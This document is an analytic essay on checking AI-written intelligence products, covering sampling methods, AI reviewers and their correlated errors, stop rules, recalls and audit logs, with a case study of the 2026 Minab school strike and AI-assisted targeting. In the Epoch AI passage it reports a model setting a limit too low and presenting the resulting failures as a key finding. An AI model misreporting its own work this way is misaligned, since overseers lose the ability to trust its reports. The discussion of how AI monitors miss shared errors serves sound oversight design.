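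Random selection doesn't reveal errors that tax auditors, or an agency's reviewers, can't recognise. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the top 1% of earners fail to report more than 20% of their income. About six percentage points of that was sophisticated evasion that random audits had not detected.

US federal regulations for cervical screening combine random and risk-based selection. Laboratories must have a senior examiner recheck at least 10% of the cases first read as negative, including both randomly selected cases and cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The laboratory must finish this second reading before it reports the results of those cases.

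Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 smears as negative and has missed an abnormality in 50 of them. A random 10% sample would include five of the missed cases on average. But suppose 500 of the smears came from high-risk patients, and 15 of the 50 missed cases were among them. If the laboratory rescreened all 500 of these and a random 500 of the rest, it would recheck about 17 missed cases for the same amount of work. These numbers are invented, and the gain depends on patient records identifying who is at high risk. About 33 of the 50 women would still be wrongly told that their smears were normal.

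### Checking everything before action

At its extreme, risk-based selection means reviewing every high-stakes product. Reading all 2,000 would take about 27 reviewers, at two hours per product. If they recognised 70% of the serious failures they read, they would catch between five and six of the eight in that group.

It may take less reviewer time to wait and check products only when someone intends to act on them. If officials were about to take consequential action on 100 products a month, checking each one against its sources would take 200 hours, which is less than two reviewers work in a month. The agency would no longer have to predict at release which products would matter. For example, reviewers would fully check a shipping summary as soon as a commander proposed to board the ship.

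Checking products when someone proposes to act on them works only if officials have to wait for the check before acting, which is hardest when the action is urgent. This method also misses failures that lead to inaction. If the assessment is that no attack is coming, and it is wrong, nobody proposes an action, so nobody checks it. An agency would still need to sample its reassuring products, particularly those about countries or groups capable of a surprise attack.

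### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. More than 150 people died, around 120 of them schoolchildren, according to Iranian officials cited in AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The school stood on land that was once part of a military base.

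The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that an officer from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, had submitted a report in April. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

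A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to AsiaOne. The mission said the US had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. It considered this reckless, not merely negligent.

Sources familiar with the US inquiry placed more emphasis on old data. Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Both accounts could be true if officers believed the commander was at a naval base and that the school building was part of it.

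At least one analyst had flagged the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. The analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the military had kept revalidating the school as a target, and what procedures analysts have for raising such concerns.

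A second warning apparently did get through. Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database alerts that intelligence on targets in Iran was badly out of date, and two sources said they did so for "expediency". Linking the analyst's tool to the target database would have fixed the first problem but not this one.

Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that US forces had already adopted practices such as using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike. But target vetting, the step that tests the underlying intelligence, is optional. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this target.

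### Did AI contribute?

The military used AI widely in choosing targets. The main system, Palantir's Maven, combines data from many sensors and helps officers plan strikes. Anthropic's model Claude was built into Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

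Whether AI had any part in selecting the school is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably human and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its own sources. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

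The outdated entry is much better documented than any AI mistake. The analyst's note shows that the entry was already wrong in 2019, years before the military combined Claude with Maven. It is plausible that AI still made the error more dangerous by producing targets faster than people could check them, but the published accounts do not show that this happened.

### What would have caught it?

Random review would probably have missed the school. If reviewers had checked 500 of the 13,000 targets at random, they would have had less than a 4% chance of including it.

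A risk score might have done better, but only because a strike is so consequential. The target came from an official database, so its sourcing would have looked sound, and it agreed with every earlier judgment about the building. A score based on whether sourcing was thin or conclusions had changed would have rated it low-risk.

Choosing the target for review would not have been enough either, unless the reviewers started from fresh evidence about the building. Semafor reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that public information showed a school. But reviewers who had only the outdated information and did not compare old images with current ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

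If each such check took two hours, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 people an eight-hour day, which would be hard to arrange on the first day of a war. But Kaine describes the initial targets as coming from preselected lists. If so, analysts could have done much of the work beforehand and rechecked only what might have changed.

Central Command has since moved in this direction, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Staff now refresh planned targets before anyone authorises a strike, and use more public information about civilian activity. Maven can reassess the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies for analysts, but it can't correct the official database. Unless a person changes the entry, the same building could end up on another target list.

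## Can AI do the first reading and leave people a sample?

A risk score uses only a few facts about a product, such as who will receive it. An AI reviewer could read the full text of all 100,000 products, a job that would otherwise take about 1,330 people. People would then read every product the AI flags, plus a random sample of the ones it passes.

Suppose the AI flags 2,000 products and passes 98,000. Reading the flagged products would take about 27 reviewers, in addition to the seven who read a sample of 500 passed ones. The agency would have to either hire them or set the AI to flag fewer products and so miss more errors. If the AI wrongly flagged 3% of sound products, those false alarms alone would require about 2,900 readings a month.

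Even a weak AI reviewer could stop more serious failures than random reading. If people read 2,500 products a month chosen at random, they would find one of the month's ten serious failures about once every four months. If the AI flagged only two of the ten, people would see two every month. But the agency would also want to know how many serious failures the AI had missed, and it can't rely on the AI to count them.

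### What an AI can check against a record

Part of a reviewer's job is to check whether a cited source supports the sentence that cites it. If a product cites an intercept for the claim that a tank brigade moved on 3 May, an AI with access to the intercept can check the unit and the date. It can do this for every citation in every product, while a person with two hours opens only the sources behind the main judgments. An AI can also check whether the text includes a source's caveats, and whether a judgment has changed since last month without explanation.

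A claim can match the record and still be false. An AI checking the Minab target against the official database would have found a match, because the database was out of date.

Other parts of the job have no document to check against. A reviewer may have to decide whether a general's threat is a bluff, or whether a missing caveat would change what a minister does. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, an August 2026 study of AI exam marking, suggests how much harder these judgements are. It reports that small, cheap models gave almost the same marks as the most expensive ones when they had a marking scheme with the official answer. Without the scheme, the models gave higher marks and agreed less with one another. The official answer accounted for nearly all of this difference, and a new assessment of a foreign government's intentions doesn't have one.

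An agency can at least write a detailed checklist. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) describes an AI reviewer for reports from security operations centres, the teams that watch computer networks for attacks. It breaks each checklist item into smaller questions that fit the report, then combines the results with an overall evaluation. The paper warns that a general-purpose model may still judge differently from practitioners because it lacks their knowledge of the field.

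Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, found a similar divide between defined tasks and open-ended ones. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the standards the group sets for employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) says the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worse at designing experiments and interpreting results. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in its own experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

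Newer models did not change the overall verdict. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the employee standard. These studies tested models as workers rather than as reviewers, but a reviewer that made GPT-6 Astra's mistake would pass a badly supported finding as an important one.

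US agencies have started building AI reviewers. The CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, has a programme called REASON that comments on the evidence and reasoning in draft reports. IARPA compares the tool to a grammar checker and promises independent testing, but its *REASON* page gives no results. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a US Air Force unit still asks, as an open research question, how to verify that AI-written summaries meet Directive 203.

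### How often do AI graders agree with experts?

The published test closest to intelligence review is *GeopoliticalQA*, by Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026). They collected 415 public reports on geopolitics and security from think tanks, governments and other bodies, and had an AI write 5,525 questions and answers based on them. Three analysts graded samples of these on a three-point scale for qualities such as clarity and the answer's faithfulness to the source passages. Three AI models then graded the same items.

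The best of them, GPT-5.4, gave the same grade as the first analyst 80% of the time, the second 75% and the third 63%. The analysts agreed with their two colleagues 78%, 79% and 69% of the time, respectively, so the AI matched each analyst about as often as their colleagues did. The third analyst, who has the lowest figures, was consistently stricter than the others.

This is encouraging, but the task was easier than reviewing an assessment. The graders judged short answers with the relevant passages in front of them, so much of the work was checking against a record. Most answers were also good, and graders who give top marks freely will often agree. Corrected for chance, the analysts' agreement with each other averaged only 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

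This problem would be worse for an agency. If 2% of its products were flawed, an AI that passed everything would agree with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure of an AI reviewer, and the agency should instead check how often the AI flags products that experts consider flawed.

Results vary more for financial reports, which, like intelligence products, argue from evidence to a judgment. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) compared AI graders with experts on the qualitative side of AI-written investment reports. On the reports from OpenAI's system, GPT-5 matched the experts in 75% of comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 45% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 30%. These models are now old and the test covered only eight companies, but an agency choosing among the three without such a test could have picked the one that matched experts least often.

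Older AI graders were also much too generous with conflict reports. *Towards Automated Situation Awareness* (Nemkova, Polat and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that wrote reports on countries such as Sudan and Myanmar. Two senior staff at the United Nations Development Programme, the intended readers, answered yes-or-no questions about each report, such as whether it seemed complete. They awarded 60% to 64% of the possible points. Three AI models answered the same questions and awarded 78% to 100%.

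GPT-4o gave its own reports a perfect score and those by Meta's Llama 3 93%. The gap may reflect quality rather than favouritism, because the UN staff also usually preferred GPT-4o's reports and Llama 3 rated its own below GPT-4o's. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no bias towards a grader's own model family when the grader had a marking scheme. An agency could therefore expect less favouritism in checks of citations than in judgments of overall quality.

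### Errors that the writer and the reviewer share

A reviewer is most useful if its mistakes differ from the writer's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For a second set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

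Using a reviewer from a different developer may not help much. In the set of 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about two percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern continues, a larger proportion of the mistakes will be shared as models improve, even though there will be fewer mistakes overall.

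Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. The marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. Some markers also greatly overrated models from their own company. An agency that measured its error rate this way could underestimate the errors of a weak writer and overestimate those of a strong one.

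The 60% figure covers only cases where both models are wrong, so it is not the share of a writer's errors that a reviewer would miss. Suppose the writer has misread an ambiguous source in ten products, and the reviewer, reading the same sources, misreads five of them, three in the same way as the writer. The reviewer passes those three. In the other two, its misreading differs from the writer's, so it still finds a conflict with the product and flags it for a person to resolve.

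The danger may be smaller in practice. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and a multiple-choice question allows only a few wrong answers. The marker also relied on its own answers, while an AI reviewer could open the sources. Checking them should help most with misquoted documents and least with judgments about what a document means.

### A better error rate from the same 500 readings

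Although an AI reviewer makes mistakes, the agency can use it to estimate the overall error rate more precisely. Prediction-powered inference combines many AI labels with a few trusted human ones. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the AI's accuracy, and that a more accurate AI makes them narrower.

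Let each product score 1 if a reviewer marks it as flawed and 0 if not. The estimated error rate is

average AI score over all products + average of (human score − AI score) in the sample.

Suppose the AI flags 2,000 of 100,000 products as flawed, or 2%. People then read 500 of the 100,000, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's verdicts. They find two flawed products that the AI passed and clear one that it flagged. The error rate in the sample is therefore (2 − 1)/500, or 0.2 percentage points, higher by the human count than by the AI's. Adding this to the AI's 2% gives a corrected error rate of 2.2%. If the AI is too lenient across the whole output, it will on average be equally lenient in a random sample, so the correction makes up the difference.

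The combined estimate is more precise because the AI has read every product, so its average score has no sampling error and chance affects only the correction. Suppose the true rate is 2%, and the AI and the human reviewers disagree on 0.5% of products, evenly in both directions. The difference between their scores is then +1 for 0.25% of products, −1 for another 0.25% and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.005. If people read 500 products, the standard error is √(0.005/500), or 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.63 for the human readings alone. Without the AI, people would have to read nearly 2,000 products to get the same precision.

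But 0.5% is optimistic. It means the AI flags 1,750 of the 2,000 flawed products and raises only 250 false alarms. If it caught half of the flawed products and half of its flags were false, the disagreement would be 2% and the standard error would return to 0.63 points.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version of the formula that multiplies the AI's score in both parts by an adjustable weight. A weight of zero ignores the AI, and a weight of one gives the formula above. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight, and with a suitable weight it is at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone. For the AI that is right half the time, a weight of about 0.5 would lower the standard error to 0.55 points. In 2024, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues published a stratified version for evaluating language models, one of several refinements cited in *Demystifying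 Prediction Powered Inference* (2026).

The confidence interval can be misleading when the AI and its reviewers rarely disagree. If they disagree on 0.5% of products, a sample of 500 contains only two or three disagreements on average, and about 8% of samples contain none. For samples with none, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as though the agency knew the rate exactly. Combining several months of samples would largely avoid this problem.

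Prediction-powered inference improves the estimate of the failure rate but doesn't locate any more failures. Finding two flawed products that the AI passed in a sample of 500 suggests that there are about 400 in the whole output, but the agency can correct only the two it has found.

The method is even less useful for serious failures. If the AI passed all ten and raised no false alarms about serious failures, the corrected estimate would be zero in nearly every month and 200 in most of the others, so no single month's estimate would be any use.

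The formula also treats the human verdict as the truth. If the human reviewers and the AI both miss a misused intercept, their scores agree and the formula makes no correction.

### Sampling what the AI passed

Lawyers have long faced a similar problem. Each side in a lawsuit may have to search millions of emails for relevant ones, and software now decides which ones people read. To check the software, lawyers use an elusion test. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, defines this test as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. Lawyers use the share of relevant documents in the sample to estimate how many the software missed.

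An elusion test can settle disputes about whether a search was good enough. In a patent case over a neck-worn fan, described by the law firm Sidley, the parties disagreed about whether the plaintiff had produced all the relevant emails. Both sides accepted an order that required the plaintiff to redo part of the work and run the test.

At the agency, the discard pile is the 98,000 products the AI passed. Suppose people read all 2,000 products it flagged and find 1,750 flawed ones, including eight serious failures. They also read 500 of the passed products and find one ordinary flaw and no serious failures. Assume for now that they judge every product correctly.

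| | All flawed products | Serious failures |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 2,000 flagged products | 1,750 | 8 |
| Found among 500 passed products | 1 | 0 |
| Upper bound on the number left among the 98,000 | About 930 | About 585 |
| Lowest share the AI may have flagged | 65% | 1.3% |

The test works well for ordinary flaws, but it shows almost nothing about serious failures. Even if the AI missed 930 ordinary flaws, it flagged 1,750 of 2,680, or about 65%. It flagged only eight serious failures and may have missed as many as 585, so the agency can't claim that the AI catches even 2% of them.

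The AI might have caught eight of ten serious failures. But if it had missed 100, a sample of 500 products it passed would still contain no serious failures about 60% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the AI had caught at least half, people would have to read about 28,000 passed products and find no serious failures.

Managers could easily mistake a clean elusion test for proof that the AI works. Serious failures make up only 0.01% of the agency's products, so they would be just as rare in the discard pile if the AI had picked its 2,000 flags at random. ACEDS notes that when relevant documents are very rare, estimating the share a search found takes a burdensome amount of reading.

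An elusion sample also misses errors by the people who read the flagged products. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the discard pile can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends also sampling documents that people have already reviewed. *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, from the software company Relativity, similarly recommends a test that samples all documents, whatever the software or a reviewer decided about them. For the agency, this would mean having a second person recheck some of the flagged products that the first reader cleared. Otherwise, if the AI correctly flagged a serious failure and a tired reader dismissed the flag, no later check would cover it.

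### Is it worth having AI read everything?

The AI reviewer removes the errors it recognises, so the products it passes are not a random selection of the writer's work. The errors left in them are more likely to be ones that neither the writer nor the reviewer can detect. Readers may still trust these products more because they have passed a review.

The agency could reduce the overlap by giving the reviewer a different task from the writer's. For instance, the reviewer could first write its own judgment from the question and the raw sources, without seeing the draft. If this differed from the product's judgment, a person would read both. That would stop the reviewer from going along with the draft, but both models could still misread a source in the same way or accept the same forged document as real.

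Several AI reviewers could also work in parallel. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three AI graders with three experienced financial analysts on 4,052 judgments about reports. The AI graders disagreed with each other on 616 judgments, and the analysts also disagreed among themselves on 60% of those. Disagreement between AI reviewers may therefore be a good reason to have a person review the product. Because models often share errors, agreement between AI reviewers is weaker evidence that the product is sound.

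Planted errors are much easier to use with an AI reviewer than with people. The agency could plant 1,000 in a test set, and if the AI flagged 800, the 95% interval for its sensitivity to those errors would run from about 77% to 82%. But the AI might miss more of the errors that a similar model makes naturally. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pairing of model and marker against known correct answers. The agency would need to test the reviewer on real errors by the same AI writer, which accumulate slowly, and test again whenever either model changes.

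On balance, the agency should have AI read every product, mainly because reading a random sample stops so few serious failures. The case is strongest for checks against a record, where the AI can cover every citation and a person can quickly confirm what it finds. It is much weaker for judgments of what a foreign government intends, because no published test shows that AI reviewers catch serious mistakes in them. The agency should therefore still have people read a random sample of the products the AI passes, and a person should still check the sources before anyone boards a ship or launches a strike.

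## What should happen when a sample turns up an error?

Suppose a reviewer finds one flawed product in a random sample of 500 out of 100,000. That product is easy to correct, but each product in the sample represents 200, so the AI has probably released about 199 other flawed products that nobody has read. How the agency handles those depends on why it took the sample.

If the agency drew the sample to measure quality, it adds the error to its count and updates its estimate of the error rate. The products may have gone out weeks earlier, as they have when ODNI grades a year's reports. If the agency drew the sample to decide whether to release a batch of products, it holds the batch until reviewers have read the sample, and it sets in advance how many errors will block release. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook by the US standards institute, stresses that this second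 kind of sampling is meant to decide about a batch, not to estimate its quality.

### Holding a batch

Manufacturers call the second kind acceptance sampling. An inspector draws n items at random from a batch and rejects the whole batch if more than a preset number of them are defective. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* calls this number c. According to NIST, the US military first used acceptance sampling for bullets in the Second World War, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship and testing none risked malfunctions in battle.

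Sampling carries two risks. Producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a batch that is good enough, and consumer's risk is the chance of accepting one that is too bad. Suppose the agency divides its monthly output into four batches of 25,000 products, reads 125 from each and rejects a batch if it finds four or more flawed ones. If 1% of products are flawed, which the agency can tolerate, it will reject about 4% of batches. If 5% are flawed, which it can't tolerate, it will accept about 12%.

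The agency could lower the consumer's risk with a stricter rule. *MIL-STD-1916*, the Department of Defense's (1996) standard for accepting goods from contractors, allows no defects in the sample. Under that rule, with 125 readings per batch, the agency would reject 72% of batches with a 1% error rate.

Inspectors traditionally check every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones, as *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (Girshick, 1948) describes. The agency's seven reviewers would need about four years to do this for one batch of 25,000. The agency would therefore have to respond to a rejected batch differently, such as by repairing the AI, having it write the batch again and then drawing a new sample.

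Accepting a batch doesn't make it safe either. If the month's ten serious failures are spread evenly, each batch contains two or three, and the 125 readings have only about a 1% chance of including one. The agency would also deliver some of its intelligence a week late.

### Dodge's continuous plan

Harold Dodge, who worked on quality control for the Bell Telephone system, published a plan in 1943 that needs no batches. It suits a steady stream of items, such as parts on a conveyor belt or assessments from an AI:

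1. Inspect every item until i in a row are sound.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f, chosen without bias.
3. After finding a defect, return to step 1.

Inspectors correct or replace each defect they find, and everything they don't inspect goes out.

The workload depends on the error rate p. Let u be the average number of products that pass during a spell of full inspection, and v the average number during a spell of sampling. Reviewers read all of the first and a fraction f of the second, so

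share inspected = (u + fv) / (u + v).

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives Dodge's formulas for the two spells. They assume that each product has the same independent chance of being flawed. With q = 1 − p,

u = (1 − qⁱ) / (p qⁱ) and v = 1 / (fp).

The second formula is easier to understand. Reviewers read 1/p products on average to find a flaw, and during sampling they read only one in every 1/f products.

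Suppose the agency sets i at 100 and f at 0.5%, its present sampling fraction. With a 1% error rate, u is about 173 and v is 20,000, so reviewers read 273 of every 20,173 products, or about 1,350 a month. The table gives the results for other error rates, assuming each product takes two hours to review. The last column shows how far the AI's output would have to fall for 500 readings a month to be enough.

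| AI's error rate | Products read a month | Reviewers needed | Error rate after correction | Monthly output that 500 readings would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 18 | 0.99% | 36,900 |
| 2% | 3,650 | 49 | 1.93% | 13,700 |
| 3% | 9,600 | 127 | 2.71% | 5,200 |
| 5% | 45,900 | 612 | 2.70% | 1,100 |

At a 1% AI error rate, the agency would nearly triple its reading but leave the released error rate almost unchanged. Reviewers can correct only what they read, so reading 1.35% of the products removes 1.35% of the flaws. The plan noticeably improves the output only when the AI makes enough errors to keep reviewers on full inspection much of the time. The released error rate peaks at about 3.1%, when the AI's own rate is about 4%, and falls at higher AI error rates because reviewers are reading so much.

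The 3.1% limit holds only if the AI's error rate stays constant. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit without that assumption, but the limit is higher. By the formula in Hryniewicz's overview, the agency's limit would be 66%. The agency would reach it only if every product the AI wrote was sound during full inspection and flawed during sampling.

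The same arithmetic applies to other plans, including one Girshick describes that the US Census Bureau used in the 1940s for clerical errors in coding and punching cards. The agency could adapt it to guarantee that released products had an average error rate of 1% or less, even if the AI's own rate varied. Reviewers would read one product in every 200. If they found five flaws before completing 500 readings, they would read every product in a block large enough to make up the shortfall. With a 2% error rate, the fifth flaw would turn up after about 250 readings, and reviewers would then have to read the next 50,000 products. They would therefore have to read about half of all products to halve the error rate through reading alone.

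### Why a small staff must be able to stop the AI

At a 1% error rate, each period of sampling under Dodge's plan lasts about six days. The AI writes around 200 flawed products in that time, and reviewers find one. They must then read an average of 173 products to get 100 sound ones in a row. The AI writes that many in about 75 minutes, but seven reviewers need ten days to read them. The agency must either pause the AI until the reviewers catch up or abandon the plan and release unread products.

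Industrial standards give inspection priority over output. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* (2011), which preserves an older US military standard, requires the factory to curtail the flow of products until inspectors can begin full inspection. If full inspection goes on for long, the supplier must fix the process, and the customer may stop accepting products in the meantime. ASTM allows such plans for data and records as well as for manufactured goods. But inspection must be fairly quick and easy, with enough people nearby to inspect everything when necessary, and the agency meets neither condition.

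Hryniewicz also considers returning to full inspection after a single defect the weakest part of Dodge's plan, because the constant switching is hard to organise. In a later version, inspectors return only if they find a second defect soon after the first. If "soon" means within the next 100 readings, the agency's workload at a 1% error rate drops from 1,350 products a month to about 830, which is still too many. ASTM forbids this version for critical defects, those that could endanger people.

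False alarms would add much more work. The reviewers described earlier would flag 3.7% of products when only 1% are flawed. If every flag triggered full inspection, they would have to read about 17,400 products a month. A second reviewer should therefore check each flag against the sources before the flag stops anything.

### When is stopping worth it?

For a process with a constant error rate, economists of inspection recommend inspecting every item if the rate is above the break-even point and none if it is below. The break-even rate is c/(s − r), where c is the cost of inspecting one item, s is the harm from releasing a flawed one, and r is the cost of correcting it.

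The earlier examples can supply rough figures. If one unit of harm equals one hour of work, an ordinary flaw does one hour of harm and a serious failure does 1,000. Reading a product takes two hours, and we can assume that correcting one takes another hour. In the high-stakes group, 100 of the 2,000 products were flawed and eight of those were serious failures, so the average flaw did about 81 hours of harm. The break-even rate is 2/(81 − 1), or 2.5%. The actual rate was 5%, so the agency should read them all, even if its reviewers catch only 70% of the flaws. Among routine products, the average flaw did about two hours of harm and the break-even rate is above 100%, so no error rate would justify reading all of them.

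The numbers are invented, but the pattern probably holds in practice. For routine products, sampling is useful mainly for detecting changes in the error rate. Hryniewicz therefore argues that a future standard should aim to confirm that a process is still good and to signal quickly if it has deteriorated. A process that stays bad should stop until someone has found and removed the cause.

A simple count would work better for the agency than Dodge's plan. If the agency tolerates a 1% error rate, it should expect about five flaws in 500 readings. It could decide in advance to pause routine production when a month's confirmed flaws reach 11. With a true error rate of 1%, chance alone would trigger a pause only about once in six years. If the rate jumped to 3%, the rule would trigger a pause within a month about 88% of the time. A rise to 2% is harder to detect and would trigger a pause in about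 four months out of ten.

A serious failure needs a different rule, because the agency may never see a second one. When inspectors find a critical defect under *MIL-STD-1916*, the contractor must prevent delivery, notify the government, identify the cause, correct it and screen every available unit. If they find it while sampling, they must also inspect everything made since the last sound unit. At the agency that would be about 200 products, or 400 hours of reading. Checking back to the last sound unit makes sense for a machine that slips out of adjustment, because it makes bad parts one after another. An AI's errors are more likely to share a source or subject than to occur in a row, so the agency has to search for other products affected by the same cause.

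### Tracing one error

Suppose a reviewer finds an assessment that wrongly reports a general's dismissal. The agency first has to find out whether the fault lies in the model, the prompt (its instructions) or the sources. It can rerun the task, changing one thing at a time. If correcting a source's translation removes the error, the translation caused it. If the error persists with the right documents but disappears with last month's model, the new model is the likelier cause. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, the agency needs to repeat each test several times.

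The next step is to list the other products that the same cause could have affected. Suppose the cause was one translated intercept, which 40 other products used, and 12 later products drew on those 40. Checking all 52 would take about 104 hours, a tenth of the reviewers' month, and would probably correct far more flaws than checking 52 products chosen at random. If the cause was the model itself, every product it wrote could be affected, so the list wouldn't narrow the search. The agency would then need to describe the error precisely enough for an AI reviewer to search for it, and have people confirm what it finds.

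The agency also has to fix the source of the error. Withdrawing an assessment, for example, would not have corrected the outdated database entry for the school in Minab.

For correction and withdrawal, US agencies already have detailed rules. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) permits five kinds of notice:

- An administrative revision fixes something that doesn't affect the substance, such as a typo.
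- A substantive revision changes the substance without invalidating the product.
- An administrative recall withdraws a product for a technical, legal or policy reason, such as the exposure of a source.
- A substantive recall withdraws it because of serious doubts about its accuracy, its source or its judgments.
- A FISA-compliance recall withdraws it to comply with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

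The notice must go to everyone who received the original, explain the reason and tell them what to do. Each agency must be able to identify quickly which of its own products repeat or rely on a recalled one, and must warn their readers too. A shared database is meant to let anyone check whether a product has been revised or recalled.

These rules fit AI-written products well in principle, but ODNI requires a separate notice for each product. If a mistranslated term had corrupted 600 assessments, a reader who received many of them could get dozens of notices in a day and might overlook the one about an assessment that had already influenced a decision. The agency should contact that reader directly. Software can handle much of the rest, since ODNI's *Revision Recall* defines a machine-readable format for the notices. The agency could use these notices to stop its AI from drawing on withdrawn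 products.

Who may order a recall also matters. KION, a California broadcaster, reported that Tulsi Gabbard recalled an intelligence report while she was director of national intelligence. One US official called this "highly unusual", because senior officials normally leave such recalls to the agency concerned. Another defended it as a routine administrative edit. An agency would leave less room for such disputes if it decided who may order recalls before anyone knew which report would be affected.

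### The records this needs

The agency can do this tracing only if it knows what went into each product. For sources, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206) already requires much of the necessary record-keeping. Analysts must add a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source, with an identifier that leads unambiguously to the original. The agency must keep the fully sourced product as a document of record. If a source is likely to change or disappear, such as a web page or a chat transcript, the agency must normally keep a copy for at least a year.

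The directive dates from 2015 and leaves three gaps for AI-written work. It covers only the types of product that agencies designate. It requires citations for the sources behind a judgment, not for everything the writer read, so a forged document could mislead an AI without appearing in the endnotes. And a year is short, since one of the products the CIA retracted or revised in 2026 dated from 2015. Federal News Network reported that an ODNI standard from December 2024 covers the citation of public and commercial data, including AI-powered services. That standard deals with AI as a source rather than as the author.

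In June 2026, Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at the National Intelligence University, went further and called for agencies to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts used. Pfaff also proposed audit logs, and after-action reviews when AI-derived judgments lead to mistakes or inaccurate threat assessments. The proposals are brief and mainly concern analysts who work with AI, but the logs would be even more useful where no analyst was involved, because nobody could remember how the product was made.

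A description of the prompt would not be enough to rerun the task, though. For each product, the agency would need to record:

- the exact model version and its settings
- the full prompt
- every document the model retrieved, whether or not it cited it, in the version it saw
- any earlier products it used
- everyone who received the result
- the verdicts of any human or AI reviewers.

Such a log would be highly sensitive, since it would link sources to judgments and judgments to readers. Few people should be able to search all of it. But the agency has to start logging before the first error, because it can't reconstruct most of the log afterwards.

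After-action reviews begin when someone notices a mistake, usually because it caused trouble. Random sampling partly offsets this weakness by also turning up errors that have done no harm yet, which the agency can trace in the same way.

### Pausing a warning service

Stopping routine summaries for ten days may do little harm. Stopping an AI that warns of attacks is much harder to justify. Suppose it issues 1,000 warning reports a month, and a newly discovered fault has raised the share of false ones from 1% to 3%. A ten-day pause would hold back about 333 reports, around ten of them false. If one of the others was the only notice of a real attack, the pause was right only if the ten false warnings would have done more harm than missing the attack. They usually wouldn't, although the false report about the Chinese ship shows how dangerous one false warning can be.

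If the AI has been overlooking threats, its reassuring reports are worse than none. Readers who notice that reports have stopped can look elsewhere, but they can't tell when a reassuring report is wrong. The agency should therefore withdraw those reports at once, even if it keeps issuing the AI's warnings.

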